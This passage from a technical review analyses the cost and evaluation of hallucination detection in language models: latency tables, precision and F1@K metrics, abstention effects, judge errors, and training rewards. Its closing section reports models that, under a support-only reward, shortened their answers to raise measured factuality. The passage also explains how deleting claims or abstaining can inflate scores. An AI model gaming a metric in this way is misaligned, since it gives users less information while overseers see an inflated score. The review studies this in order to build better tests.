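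With one draw per sentence, checking every sentence takes an average of 0.5 + 2 + 0.28 × 1.5 = 2.9 seconds per sentence. If the system runs the slow check only on sentences that the probe flags, the flag rate also applies to the check, and the average falls to 0.5 + 0.28 × (2 + 1.5) = 1.5 seconds. The table gives the figures for a 20-sentence answer, excluding prompt processing time.

| Cost | Plain generation | Check every sentence | Check only flagged sentences |
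|---|---|---|---|
| First visible text | 0.02 s | 2.5 s, or 4.0 s after a repair | 0.5 s, or 4.0 s after a repair |
| Average time per token | 20 ms | 117 ms | 59 ms |
| Total time | 10 s | 58 s | 30 s |
| Slow checks | 0 | 20 | 5.6 |

Someone who reads five tokens a second needs five seconds for a sentence, and even a sentence that needs a repair is ready in four seconds. In either design, this reader waits only for the first sentence. A program that needs the whole answer waits three to six times as long as it would for plain generation.

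The advantage of checking only flagged sentences depends on the flag rate f. It saves 2 × (1 − f) seconds per sentence.

| Sentences flagged | Check every sentence | Check only flagged sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.58 s | 0.68 s |
| 10% | 2.65 s | 0.85 s |
| 28% | 2.92 s | 1.48 s |
| 50% | 3.25 s | 2.25 s |
| 100% | 4.00 s | 4.00 s |

The faster design misses more errors. Of every 100 sentences, 30 are false, and the probe flags 28, of which 21 are false. Checking the flagged sentences takes 56 seconds, or 2.7 seconds per false sentence. Checking the other 72 would take 144 seconds and catch at most nine more false sentences, at 16 seconds each. The extra time could be worthwhile for a medical summary but probably not for a casual question.

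With resampling, a sentence needs 1.4 draws on average at a flag rate of 28%, which takes 0.7 seconds if the probe is the only check. If the slow check runs on every draw, the average is 1.4 × 2.5 = 3.5 seconds. Rechecking each repaired sentence adds 0.28 × 2 = 0.56 seconds on average to either design in the table.

### The price of calls to other models

A judge model reads far more text than it writes. In *HalluJudge* (2026), which checks comments on program code, each check with the simplest prompt took about 3,000 input tokens and 81 to 89 output tokens. At that rate, checking a 500-token answer of 20 sentences one sentence at a time would take about 60,000 input tokens. Checking only the 28% of sentences that were flagged would take about 17,000 input tokens. The most accurate prompt cost $0.005 more per check with Gemini 3 and $0.007 more with GPT-5.1, which adds 10 to 14 cents for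 20 sentences.

Checking each claim separately requires even more calls. Obeso and colleagues point out that one sentence can contain tens of claims, each needing several searches and model calls. Varshney and colleagues needed three questions per sentence. At that rate, a 20-sentence answer takes 60 searches, or about 17 if the system checks only flagged sentences.

### Parallel and blocking work

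Generation has to wait for some work to finish. A penalty on a candidate token must be ready before the model selects the next token, and a repair must finish before the model writes a sentence that builds on it. A check can run while the model keeps writing, as long as the system can discard the new text if the earlier text fails the check.

In the invented case, the model writes four more sentences during a 2-second check. If the check passes, no time is lost. If it fails, the system discards those four sentences, repairs the one that failed and continues from there. The average time is 0.5 + 0.28 × 3.5 = 1.5 seconds per sentence, the same as for checking only flagged sentences, even though the system now checks every sentence. But it needs capacity for four checks at once, and it discards 0.28 × 4 = 1.1 sentences for every one it keeps, so the model writes more than twice as much text.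 Writing ahead is most efficient when errors are rare. If 5% of sentences failed, the system would discard only 0.2 sentences for every one it kept.

Checks on separate claims can also run in parallel, as they do in EVER. Three 2-second searches then take about two seconds but use as much computation as they would one after another.

Running two detectors at once can save less time than expected. The detector in *Grounding Probes* (2026) combines a token classifier with a probe on the hidden states of a second model. On an A100, a data-centre GPU, the classifier took 53 or 81 milliseconds per sample, depending on its size, and the second model took 60 to 198. Running both in parallel should take as long as the slower one, but with each on its own A100 in the same machine, the parallel run took 33% longer than that. At that rate, a parallel run with the slowest second model would take 263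 milliseconds, compared with 251 or 279 in sequence, depending on the classifier, so the second GPU would save little or no time. This estimate is rough because the 33% was measured on a different machine from the other times.

### What detection alone costs

A linear probe adds very little computation. In Llama-2-7B, a hidden state has 4,096 numbers, so the probe needs about 4,000 multiplications per token, compared with roughly seven billion for the model. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) timed several larger probes on this model. Run in batches, they took 0.15 to 5.62 milliseconds per answer, while generating an answer took 4.33 seconds. Storing the hidden states from all 32 layers took 24 MB for 96 tokens, so a probe that reads one layer needs 0.75 MB.

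Some detectors need more computation as the text grows. *ROM* (2026), which looks for the point where a reasoning model starts to overthink, reads the whole prefix at each token. Its cache takes 4 KiB per token, or about 40 MB for a trace of 10,000 tokens.

Slower detectors aren't necessarily more accurate. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, *PARALLAX* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.615 for a method that took 2 milliseconds per prompt, 0.751 for SAPLMA at 111 milliseconds, and 0.545 for a method that took 3.4 seconds. At 50 tokens a second, or 20 milliseconds per token, only the first of these could run at every token without slowing generation, and it is barely better than chance.

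Sampling takes more computation because the model has to write extra text, and it may be unnecessary for short questions. *The First Token Knows* (2026) compared a confidence score from a single generation with several other signals, including one that needs ten further samples. The single-generation score had the highest AUC in five of six tests and was within 0.002 of the best in the sixth. For systems that do need several samples, *Decoding Memories* (2025) proposes reusing computation for the parts the samples share.

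### Measured running times

The next table collects results for complete systems, with the fastest probes for comparison.

| System | Task and model | Hardware | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state probes | Finished answers, Llama-2-7B | GPU | Generation, 4.33 s | Up to 0.15% more |
| *LettucePrevent*, number rule | Summaries, Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B | Not stated in the article | Same model without the rule | 5% to 9% more |
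| *LettucePrevent*, trained detector | 450 RAGTruth test prompts, same models | Not stated in the article | Same model without the detector | 102%, 144% and 742% more |
| UniProbe, Samuel and colleagues | Image captions, vision-language model | Not stated on the project page | Ordinary generation | 1.06 times as long |
| Monitoring Decoding, Chang and colleagues | TriviaQA, Llama-2-7B with a 70B monitor | One A100 with 80 GB | Ordinary generation, 19.9 ms per token | 5.7 times as long |
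| SHARS, Li and colleagues | Long answers | Not stated in the summary | Always taking the most probable token | Roughly 10 to 50 times the computation, unconfirmed |
| EVER, Kang and colleagues | Biographies, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Commercial service | RARR, 210.5 s | 115 to 196 s |
| HaluGate, vLLM | Finished answers with a source | CPU | No check | 76 to 162 ms more |

The wide range for *LettucePrevent*'s trained detector comes mostly from the skip threshold. The 742% figure is for Llama-2, where the detector ran at every token. This added 72 seconds per text on average, and the slowest text took 251 seconds.

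Monitoring Decoding's speed figures are inconsistent. A latency of 113.8 milliseconds per token corresponds to 8.8 tokens a second, but Chang and colleagues report 19.0, which would make the slowdown 2.7 times instead of 5.7. It's also unclear how they ran a model with 70 billion parameters on one 80 GB card, since it needs about 140 GB at the usual 16 bits per parameter. Compressing the model or keeping part of it off the card would have affected the timing. In the same test, methods that generate eight samples took 9 to 16 times as long as ordinary generation.

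The figure for SHARS is plausible but unconfirmed. It comes from Papernotes, and the abstract by Li and colleagues gives no running time. If a 25-token sentence contains four claims, and the detector generates two questions about each claim and samples five ten-token answers to each question, the answers total 400 tokens, or 16 times the length of the sentence. The questions and any redraws add to that. The model can sample many of these answers at once, so the waiting time may grow less than the computation.

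In EVER, a biography took 196 seconds with checks from memory, 142 with checks by search, and 115 when the prompt also contained search results from the start. Retrieving early saved time, probably because fewer sentences needed a repair. EVER gives no time for generation without checks, so these figures don't show how much time the checks add.

The lower end of HaluGate's range is the sum of its parts' median times. The upper end is the sum of their 99th-percentile times, and such delays would rarely all occur together. But the final step takes 18 milliseconds per flagged span, so the 6.4 flags in the 40-entity example would bring a typical check to about 173 milliseconds. Long sources add more time, since the token detector takes about 125 milliseconds with 4,000 tokens of source text and 365 with 16,000. Running it after each of 20 sentences would mean rereading the source every time,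 which takes 2.5 seconds in total with the 4,000-token source.

vLLM also claims a 72.2% efficiency gain from skipping prompts that don't call for facts, which make up about 35% of its example traffic. Skipping 35% of the checks saves 72% of the work only if those checks would have taken much longer than the rest.

### Which figures are comparable

The percentages for *LettucePrevent*, UniProbe and Monitoring Decoding each compare a system with ordinary generation by the same model. They can't be used to rank the three systems, because the tasks, models and settings differ. The results for hidden-state probes and HaluGate cover only detection, not a rewrite or a second draft. EVER's seconds include searches and the response time of a commercial service in 2023, so dividing them by another system's seconds would be meaningless. The SHARS figure measures computation, which can differ greatly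 from waiting time.

Measured times for hidden-state probes can differ widely. SAPLMA took 111 milliseconds in *PARALLAX*, while the probes on Llama-2-7B took less than 6. The second figure leaves out the time to compute the hidden states, which the first probably includes. In live use, a probe adds that time only if it runs on a second model.

### Serving many requests at once

Most of these tests measure one answer at a time, but a server usually generates tokens for many users in one batch, so a rewind or repair for one user can delay the others. Suppose a server handles eight requests and starts the next sentence only when all eight are ready. If 28% of sentences are flagged, at least one request needs a check and repair in 93% of rounds (1 − 0.72⁸). A round then takes 0.5 + 0.93 × 3.5 = 3.7 seconds on average, although the average request needs only 1.5 seconds.

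Continuous batching remedies this by letting requests join and leave the batch at every token, so the server can set a flagged request aside during the check and give its place to another. But the paused request's stored attention state still takes up memory. If memory limits how many requests the server can hold, and each sentence now takes 1.5 seconds instead of 0.5, the server can finish only about a third as many answers per hour. It can move the state to ordinary memory during a long search, but moving it back also takes time.

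Tests with one request can also underestimate the computing capacity that extra drafts use. When a GPU serves a single user, much of its time goes to loading the model's weights from memory, so it can generate three versions of a sentence in little more time than one. On a busy server, the extra versions take capacity from other users. If the draws are independent, drawing three versions at once leaves no acceptable sentence in only 2% of cases (0.28³). However, this always takes three draws, while drawing one at a time until a sentence is acceptable takes 1.4 on average.

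Operators should measure a detector under realistic load. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) does this for a hidden-state probe by varying the number of simultaneous requests and recording the time to the first token separately from the time between tokens. It also separates probing the prompt from probing only the new text, because probing the prompt can delay the first token.

### What else the same computation could buy

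A system that takes three times as long as plain generation should outperform both plain generation and the best alternative that takes the same time. One alternative is to search before writing. In the invented example, a single 2-second search would extend the 20-sentence answer from 10 to 12 seconds, plus a little time to process a longer prompt, while checking flagged sentences extends it to 30. In EVER's biography tests, searching first took less computation and was about as accurate.

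The extra computation could instead go to a larger model. Computation per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so three times the computation could run a model about three times the size. In Monitoring Decoding, if the 7B model writes each token and the 70B monitor reads it, each token takes about 77 units of computation before any revisions, counting one unit per billion parameters. The 70B model writing alone would take 70. Monitoring can still save time, because the large model reads three tokens in one pass but has to write them one by one. The *PrefixNLI* experiment was a fairer test, because it compared the guided 3B model with an 8B model that took about as long.

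The operator could also generate several complete answers and keep the best. In *The Cost of Knowing*, Li, Gao and Wang (2026) tested this with GPT-4o-mini on about 800 news summaries, using an automatic score for agreement with the source.

| Summaries per article | Factuality score | Tokens | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9144 | 1.62 million | 9,120 s |
| 2 | 0.9167 | 3.40 million | 19,150 s |
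| 4 | 0.9169 | 6.32 million | 35,570 s |

Going from one summary to four nearly quadrupled the tokens and the time for a gain of 0.0025. Operators should look at these raw counts because the experiment's combined score subtracts a penalty for resource use that is scaled to the system that uses the most in each comparison. The penalty is exactly 0.4 in all three rows, so four summaries still score higher than one.

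Generating many answers and keeping the best one takes less computation if weak candidates are stopped early. In one example from *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (2024), Llama-3-8B started 1,000 answers, and a reward model scored them after 256 tokens. Dropping the low-scoring ones saved about 85.5% of the tokens. However, the reward model rated general quality, and scoring at 256 tokens can't catch a false date that appears later.

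## Testing whether the text became more factual or only shorter

Comparing systems that use the same computation also requires measuring the text they deliver. Most tests on long text have used factual precision, the share of claims that are supported, but a system can raise its precision just by deleting claims.

Mulakkayala and colleagues located 6,921 claims in answers where people had already marked the hallucinations, and 1,206 of the claims overlapped a marked passage. Their verifier flagged 1,035 of these and 1,549 of the other 5,715. Deleting every flagged claim raises precision from 83% to 96%, but it adds no true claims and removes 27% of those the text had.

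### What FActScore measures

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, defined the version of factual precision that many biography tests use. An evaluator splits a text into n claims, each with a single piece of information, and checks them against a source such as Wikipedia:

score of one text = supported claims / n

A model's score is the average over the prompts it answers, so abstentions don't count. The paper warns that a model can score higher by abstaining too often or stating fewer facts.

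*FActScore* gives every claim the same weight, as does *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version. In medical advice, deleting "unless you have kidney disease" therefore affects the score as much as deleting a remark about the colour of the tablets.

This definition has no length penalty, but an evaluator can add one by multiplying the score by exp(1 − γ/n) when the number of claims, n, is below a minimum γ. With γ = 10, a text of eight claims keeps 78% of its score and a text of five keeps 37%. This prevents a single safe sentence from getting full marks, but the penalty doesn't apply when a text is cut from 40 claims to 10.

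### F1@K and the choice of K

Wei and colleagues (2024) proposed a measure called F1@K in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, the work that introduced LongFact. It rewards a text for the number of supported claims, up to a target K. VeriScore uses the same formula, which Luo and colleagues give as follows, with S for the number of supported claims:

P = S / n

R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

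P is the factual precision, and R is a form of recall that treats K supported claims as a complete answer.

Whether a deletion counts as an improvement can depend on K. The table uses the average counts from the 40-entity example, with 70% recall and a 10% false positive rate.

| Version | True entities | False entities | Precision | F1@10 | F1@40 | F1@80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 36 | 4 | 90% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
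| Omit flagged entities | 32.4 | 1.2 | 96% | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Stop at the first flag | 5.1 | 0.2 | 96% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Omission raises F1@K when K is 10, because both versions have more than ten true entities and losing some doesn't lower the score. It lowers F1@K when K is 40 or 80. Precision can't be used to distinguish omission from stopping, but stopping lowers F1@K sharply.

When S is below K, the formula simplifies to 2S / (n + K). It follows that deleting a few claims raises the score only if

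flag precision > 1 − F1@K / 2

With K = 40, deleting flagged claims would raise F1@K only if more than 1 − 0.45 = 55% of the flags were right, but in this example 44% are. This threshold is never below 50%, because F1@K can't exceed 1. In Mulakkayala and colleagues' test, only 40% of the flags were right, so deleting flagged claims would lower F1@K on average for answers with fewer than K supported claims.

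K should reflect how much a user wants to know, and the evaluator should choose it before seeing any results. If K were the average number of claims in the system's output, it would fall whenever the system wrote less, and the measure would no longer penalise short answers. If the evaluator also reports the counts of true and false claims, readers can apply a different K.

### Counting the questions a system declines

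Declining hard questions raises accuracy on the remaining ones without improving any answer. Bhatnagar and colleagues had Qwen-2.5-7B answer TriviaQA questions and used their detector to reject those with the highest risk. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages.

| Questions answered | Accuracy on those questions | Correct per 100 questions | Wrong per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
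| 100% | 85.7% | 85.7 | 14.3 |
| 80% | 91.6% | 73.3 | 6.7 |
| 60% | 95.6% | 57.4 | 2.6 |
| 40% | 97.7% | 39.1 | 0.9 |

The first 20 rejections per 100 questions removed 7.6 wrong answers and 12.4 correct ones. Losing those correct answers may be worthwhile, but readers can't see the loss from the accuracy column alone.

Abstention also affects comparisons between models. In the human evaluation by Min and colleagues, ChatGPT scored 58.3% and InstructGPT 42.5%, but ChatGPT declined to write 14% of the biographies and InstructGPT only 0.5%. If each abstention counts as zero, the scores become 50.0% and 42.3%, and the gap shrinks from 16 points to 8.

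Some tests instead count a refusal as a success. TruthfulQA, for example, counts "I have no comment" as truthful. *Listen to the Layers* (2026) gives results for Llama-3-8B with and without these refusals. With refusals included, the decoding method DeCoRe was truthful in 68.5% of responses, compared with 66.0% for ordinary generation, but it refused 34% of the questions instead of 14%. With refusals excluded, ordinary generation was truthful more often, at 60.7% compared with 55.1%. However, DeCoRe's answers were more often informative, at 87% compared with 66%.

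Declining to answer is correct for some questions, such as those with false assumptions. *Sample, Align, Synthesize* (2025) describes a method that merges several sampled responses into one. With this method, Qwen2.5-72B answered 11% of questions with false assumptions, down from 25%. Evaluators should therefore report attempt rates separately for answerable and unanswerable questions.

### SHARS's results in numbers of facts

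The results for SHARS, which resamples rejected sentences, include the number of facts as well as precision. Like the earlier figures, they come from the Papernotes summary of Li and colleagues' work and are unconfirmed.

The table covers biographies generated by Qwen3-32B. Of the competing methods, ChatProtect removes statements that contradict each other, and Self-Endorse keeps what several samples agree on.

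| Method | Attempt rate | Supported facts | Unsupported facts | Precision | Supported facts per prompt, with abstentions as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 99.5% | 9.7 | 8.8 | 52.4% | 9.7 |
| DoLa | 95.6% | 9.3 | 8.2 | 53.1% | 8.9 |
| ChatProtect | 98.9% | 8.1 | 6.8 | 54.4% | 8.0 |
| Self-Endorse | 91.8% | 8.4 | 4.9 | 63.2% | 7.7 |
| SHARS, first setting | 92.9% | 11.7 | 4.2 | 73.5% | 10.9 |
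| SHARS, second setting | 82.4% | 11.1 | 3.1 | 78.4% | 9.1 |

For DoLa and ChatProtect, the table reverses the two counts listed in Papernotes because only this order produces the stated precision. The values in the last column are correct only if the counts are averages over answered prompts, which the summary doesn't specify.

At the first setting, SHARS removed an average of 4.6 unsupported facts. Removing them alone would have raised precision to 9.7 / 13.9 = 70%, accounting for 17 of the 21 points gained. The two extra supported facts account for the other four points, or five if they are added before the removal. Most of the rise in precision therefore came from removing unsupported facts, but the text also gained supported facts, which filtering alone can't achieve.

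Shorter text can't explain the result either. The biographies averaged 15.9 facts instead of 18.5. Cutting the ordinary biographies to that length by deleting only false facts would leave 9.7 true facts out of 15.9, a precision of only 61%.

SHARS's lower attempt rate could have left it with easier questions. The choice of people matters a great deal, because ChatGPT's precision in Min and colleagues' evaluation ranged from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Even if ordinary generation had produced no supported facts in the biographies that SHARS withheld, its average over the remaining biographies would be 9.7 × 99.5 / 92.9 = 10.4. That is an increase of only 0.7, so at least 1.3 of the two extra facts must have another cause.

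For the second setting, the same calculation gives 9.7 × 99.5 / 82.4 = 11.7 supported facts, more than the 11.1 that SHARS produced. The whole increase could therefore come from SHARS answering easier questions. If abstentions count as zero, this setting produced slightly fewer supported facts per prompt than ordinary generation. Scoring the ordinary biographies of only the people SHARS wrote about would show how much selection contributed.

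All three competing methods lost supported facts. Self-Endorse gained 11 points of precision, but it would have gained 14 if it had removed the same number of unsupported facts without losing any supported ones. The best setting of SHARS depends on how much information the user needs. F1@K is higher for the second setting when K is below about 17 and for the first when K is above that.

### A test with controls

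Net counts can hide losses. SHARS's two extra supported facts could mean that it added two and lost none, or that it added six and lost four. The following test separates these cases:

1. Choose the prompts, thresholds, K and outcome measures before looking at any results. Include prompts that the model should decline.
2. Run the same model with and without the intervention, using the same random seed where possible, so that the two texts are identical up to the first flag.
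3. Split both texts into claims and have a judge label them in one mixed list, without knowing which version each claim came from.
4. Count an original claim as kept if the new text still states or implies it, and as lost if it doesn't. Count a claim as added if the original text didn't state or imply it. Do this separately for true and false claims.
5. Examine every edited passage and count the true claims that became false, became less specific or disappeared.
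6. Treat an abstention as an empty text, so that all the true claims in the original answer count as lost.
7. Run the controls below on the same prompts.
8. Compute the difference for each prompt before averaging. To estimate the margin of error, resample whole prompts, because the claims in one answer aren't independent. Mulakkayala and colleagues resampled whole answers 10,000 times.

Controls compare the system with simpler methods. One only deletes the flagged claims, a second deletes the same number of claims at random, and a third cuts the original text from the end until it is as long as the new one. If the system resamples or rewrites, another control applies the same procedure to randomly chosen sentences. If the controls that don't use the detector improve the text as much as the system does, the detector isn't contributing.

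The next table applies the comparison to the 40-entity example. Its figures for rewriting use the rates that Varshney and colleagues measured on sentences, where rewriting corrected 58% of false claims and made 3% of true ones false.

| Version | True kept | True lost | True added | False in the text | Precision | F1@40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 36 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 90% | 0.90 |
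| Delete 6.4 entities at random | 30.2 | 5.8 | 0 | 3.4 | 90% | 0.82 |
| Delete flagged entities | 32.4 | 3.6 | 0 | 1.2 | 96% | 0.88 |
| Rewrite flagged entities | 35.9 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 94% | 0.94 |

Deletion has higher precision than rewriting, but the rewritten text has five more true entities and 1.3 more false ones. Rewriting is therefore better unless a false entity does about four times as much harm as a true one does good.

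Cutting text from the end gives the same result as random deletion if errors are spread evenly. In real text, it often does better, because precision tends to fall towards the end of an answer. Tu, Meng and colleagues also found this decline in *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation*. A system can therefore look more factual just by writing less, which is why the comparison needs texts of equal length.

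Damage is easiest to measure on answers that contain no errors. Human annotators found no hallucination in 176 of the answers that Mulakkayala and colleagues sent for repair. The pipeline edited 83.5% of these. Deletion kept 75% of their text on average, and the fullest procedure, which tries a rewrite first, kept 90%. The researchers caution that some edits may have removed errors that the annotators missed.

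The amount of remaining text is a poor guide to its content. In one restaurant description, the pipeline replaced a claim that the ambience was "classy and casual" with a sentence from the source about the menu being "too scattered and overwhelming". The study's retention measures count this as preserved content. Matching claims, as in step 4, would record one claim as lost and another as added.

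Obvious or repeated statements can also inflate the number of claims added. Evaluators should count a repeated claim once and leave out claims that don't help answer the question.

### Judges that make mistakes

Large tests usually rely on an automatic judge. At the error rates given earlier for the annotator of Obeso and colleagues, a judge accepts 84.2% of true entities and 19.4% of false ones. If its errors are unrelated to the detector's,

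measured precision = 0.194 + 0.648 × true precision

Even a text without errors would score only 84%, and any real improvement would look about a third smaller than it is. The earlier correction for annotator errors reverses both effects if the judge's error rates are the same before and after the intervention.

Those rates will change if the judge often makes the same mistakes as the detector. Omission removes the entities that the detector flags, including true ones that a similar judge would also reject. It leaves the false entities that the detector missed, which a similar judge is also likely to miss. The table shows the effect of omitting flagged entities in the 40-entity example. In the third row, the judge has the same overall error rates as in the second, but it catches only half of the false entities that passed the detector and rejects only 8% of the true ones that passed.

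| Judge | Precision before | Precision after | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 90.0% | 96.4% | 6.4 points |
| Annotator's error rates, unrelated to the detector's errors | 77.7% | 81.9% | 4.2 points |
| Same rates, with some errors shared | 77.7% | 90.5% | 12.8 points |
| The detector itself | 84.0% | 100% | 16.0 points |

If the same detector is used to remove entities and to score the result, the text will always appear more factual. For example, if the detector flagged 16% of entities at random, removing them would raise the measured precision from 84% to 100%, while the true precision would stay at 90%.

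Obeso and colleagues trained their probe on the automatic annotator's labels, so it may have learned some of the annotator's mistakes. Using the same annotator to judge text filtered by the probe would exaggerate the benefit. A human annotator who checked 50 entities agreed with 84% of the automatic labels. With a sample this small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 90%.

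Luo and colleagues reported that precision rose from 68% to 80% in their revised answers, but this result has a similar problem. They used VeriScore both to find the unreliable reasoning steps and to measure the result, so part of the rise probably reflects VeriScore's consistency with its own earlier judgments. GPT-5 classified 96% of the revised answers as containing nothing beyond the original answer and reasoning, so the gain came from removing or softening claims.

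Mulakkayala and colleagues tested how much their results depended on the judge by having three models check the same 916 answers. One of the models, Qwen-2.5-32B, was also the verifier that had selected the claims for repair. The table shows the percentage of answers in which each judge found a hallucination. Substitution replaces a claim with text from the source, or deletes the claim if replacement fails.

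| | Original | Delete | Substitute | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 93.6 | 54.4 | 61.9 | 65.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91.4 | 65.3 | 69.1 | 70.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 99.2 | 95.0 | 96.4 | 97.7 |
| Claims remaining | 100 | 62.0 | 71.6 | 79.3 |

All three judges ranked the methods in the same order, with the one that removed the most claims first. The estimated benefit of deletion was 39 points with Qwen, 26 with Llama and 4 with Gemma. Errors shared between verifier and judge could explain why Qwen's estimate is the largest, but the models also differ in how readily they report a hallucination.

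The judges agreed poorly with the human annotators. Before any repair, Qwen flagged hallucinations in 74% of the 176 error-free answers, Llama in 78% and Gemma in 98%. A fall in these percentages may therefore mean only that the judges had less text to flag.

Checking claims one by one can miss errors that arise from how the claims fit together, even if every verdict is accurate. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) built a test called MontageLie by arranging true statements into misleading stories. Existing evaluators, including those that check claims one by one, had AUCs below 0.65 on it. Deleting text can accidentally create such errors, for example by making a pronoun refer to the wrong person. At least some of the human evaluation should therefore cover whole texts, and the evaluators shouldn't know which system produced each text.

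### Rewards that make answers shorter

A model can learn to exploit the same weakness in precision during training. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a numerical reward for each answer and becomes more likely to write the kinds of answers that earned high rewards. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared several rewards for long answers. The simplest gave 1 if every sentence was supported and 0 otherwise. In early training runs with one model, answers became much shorter within a few steps.

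To reward content as well, the researchers gave each question a checklist. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each listed the points that a good answer should cover, and a third model merged the lists. The coverage score is

- 0.8 × (required points covered / required points), if any required point is missing;
- 0.8 + 0.2 × (optional points covered / optional points), if none is missing.

Suppose the checklist for Marta Ellingsen requires her profession, birthplace, year of birth and main work. A biography that omits only the year of birth scores 0.8 × 3/4 = 0.6, however many minor facts it adds. The combined reward gives a weight of 0.5 to full support, 0.4 to coverage and 0.1 to whether a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model.

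| Model | Reward | Fully supported answers | Coverage | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | No further training | 21% | 0.46 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Support only | 41% | 0.33 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Coverage only | 10% | 0.55 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Combined | 27% | 0.50 | 24.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | No further training | 21% | 0.36 | 19.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Support only | 51% | 0.16 | 8.6 |
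| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Coverage only | 15% | 0.53 | 34.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Combined | 38% | 0.46 | 17.8 |

Rewarding only support roughly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but the answers left out much of what the questions asked for. Writing fewer claims may account for much of that improvement. If each claim has a 90.8% chance of being supported and errors are independent, 21.4% of answers with 16 claims are fully supported. With 11.7 claims, the share rises to 32%, which would account for more than half of Qwen's gain. Length probably contributes less than this because errors cluster. For answers with 36 claims, the same calculation gives 3%, but the measured share was 10%.

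The support-only reward also made the models worse at other tasks. DeepSeek's success rate on CL-bench, a set of tasks scored against checklists, fell from 6.4% to 1.7%. Only the combined reward improved both models on all three measures: the share of fully supported answers, CL-bench and creative writing.

When the models wrote biographies from memory, the share of fully supported answers stayed near zero with every reward. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the models' limited knowledge of the people they were writing about.
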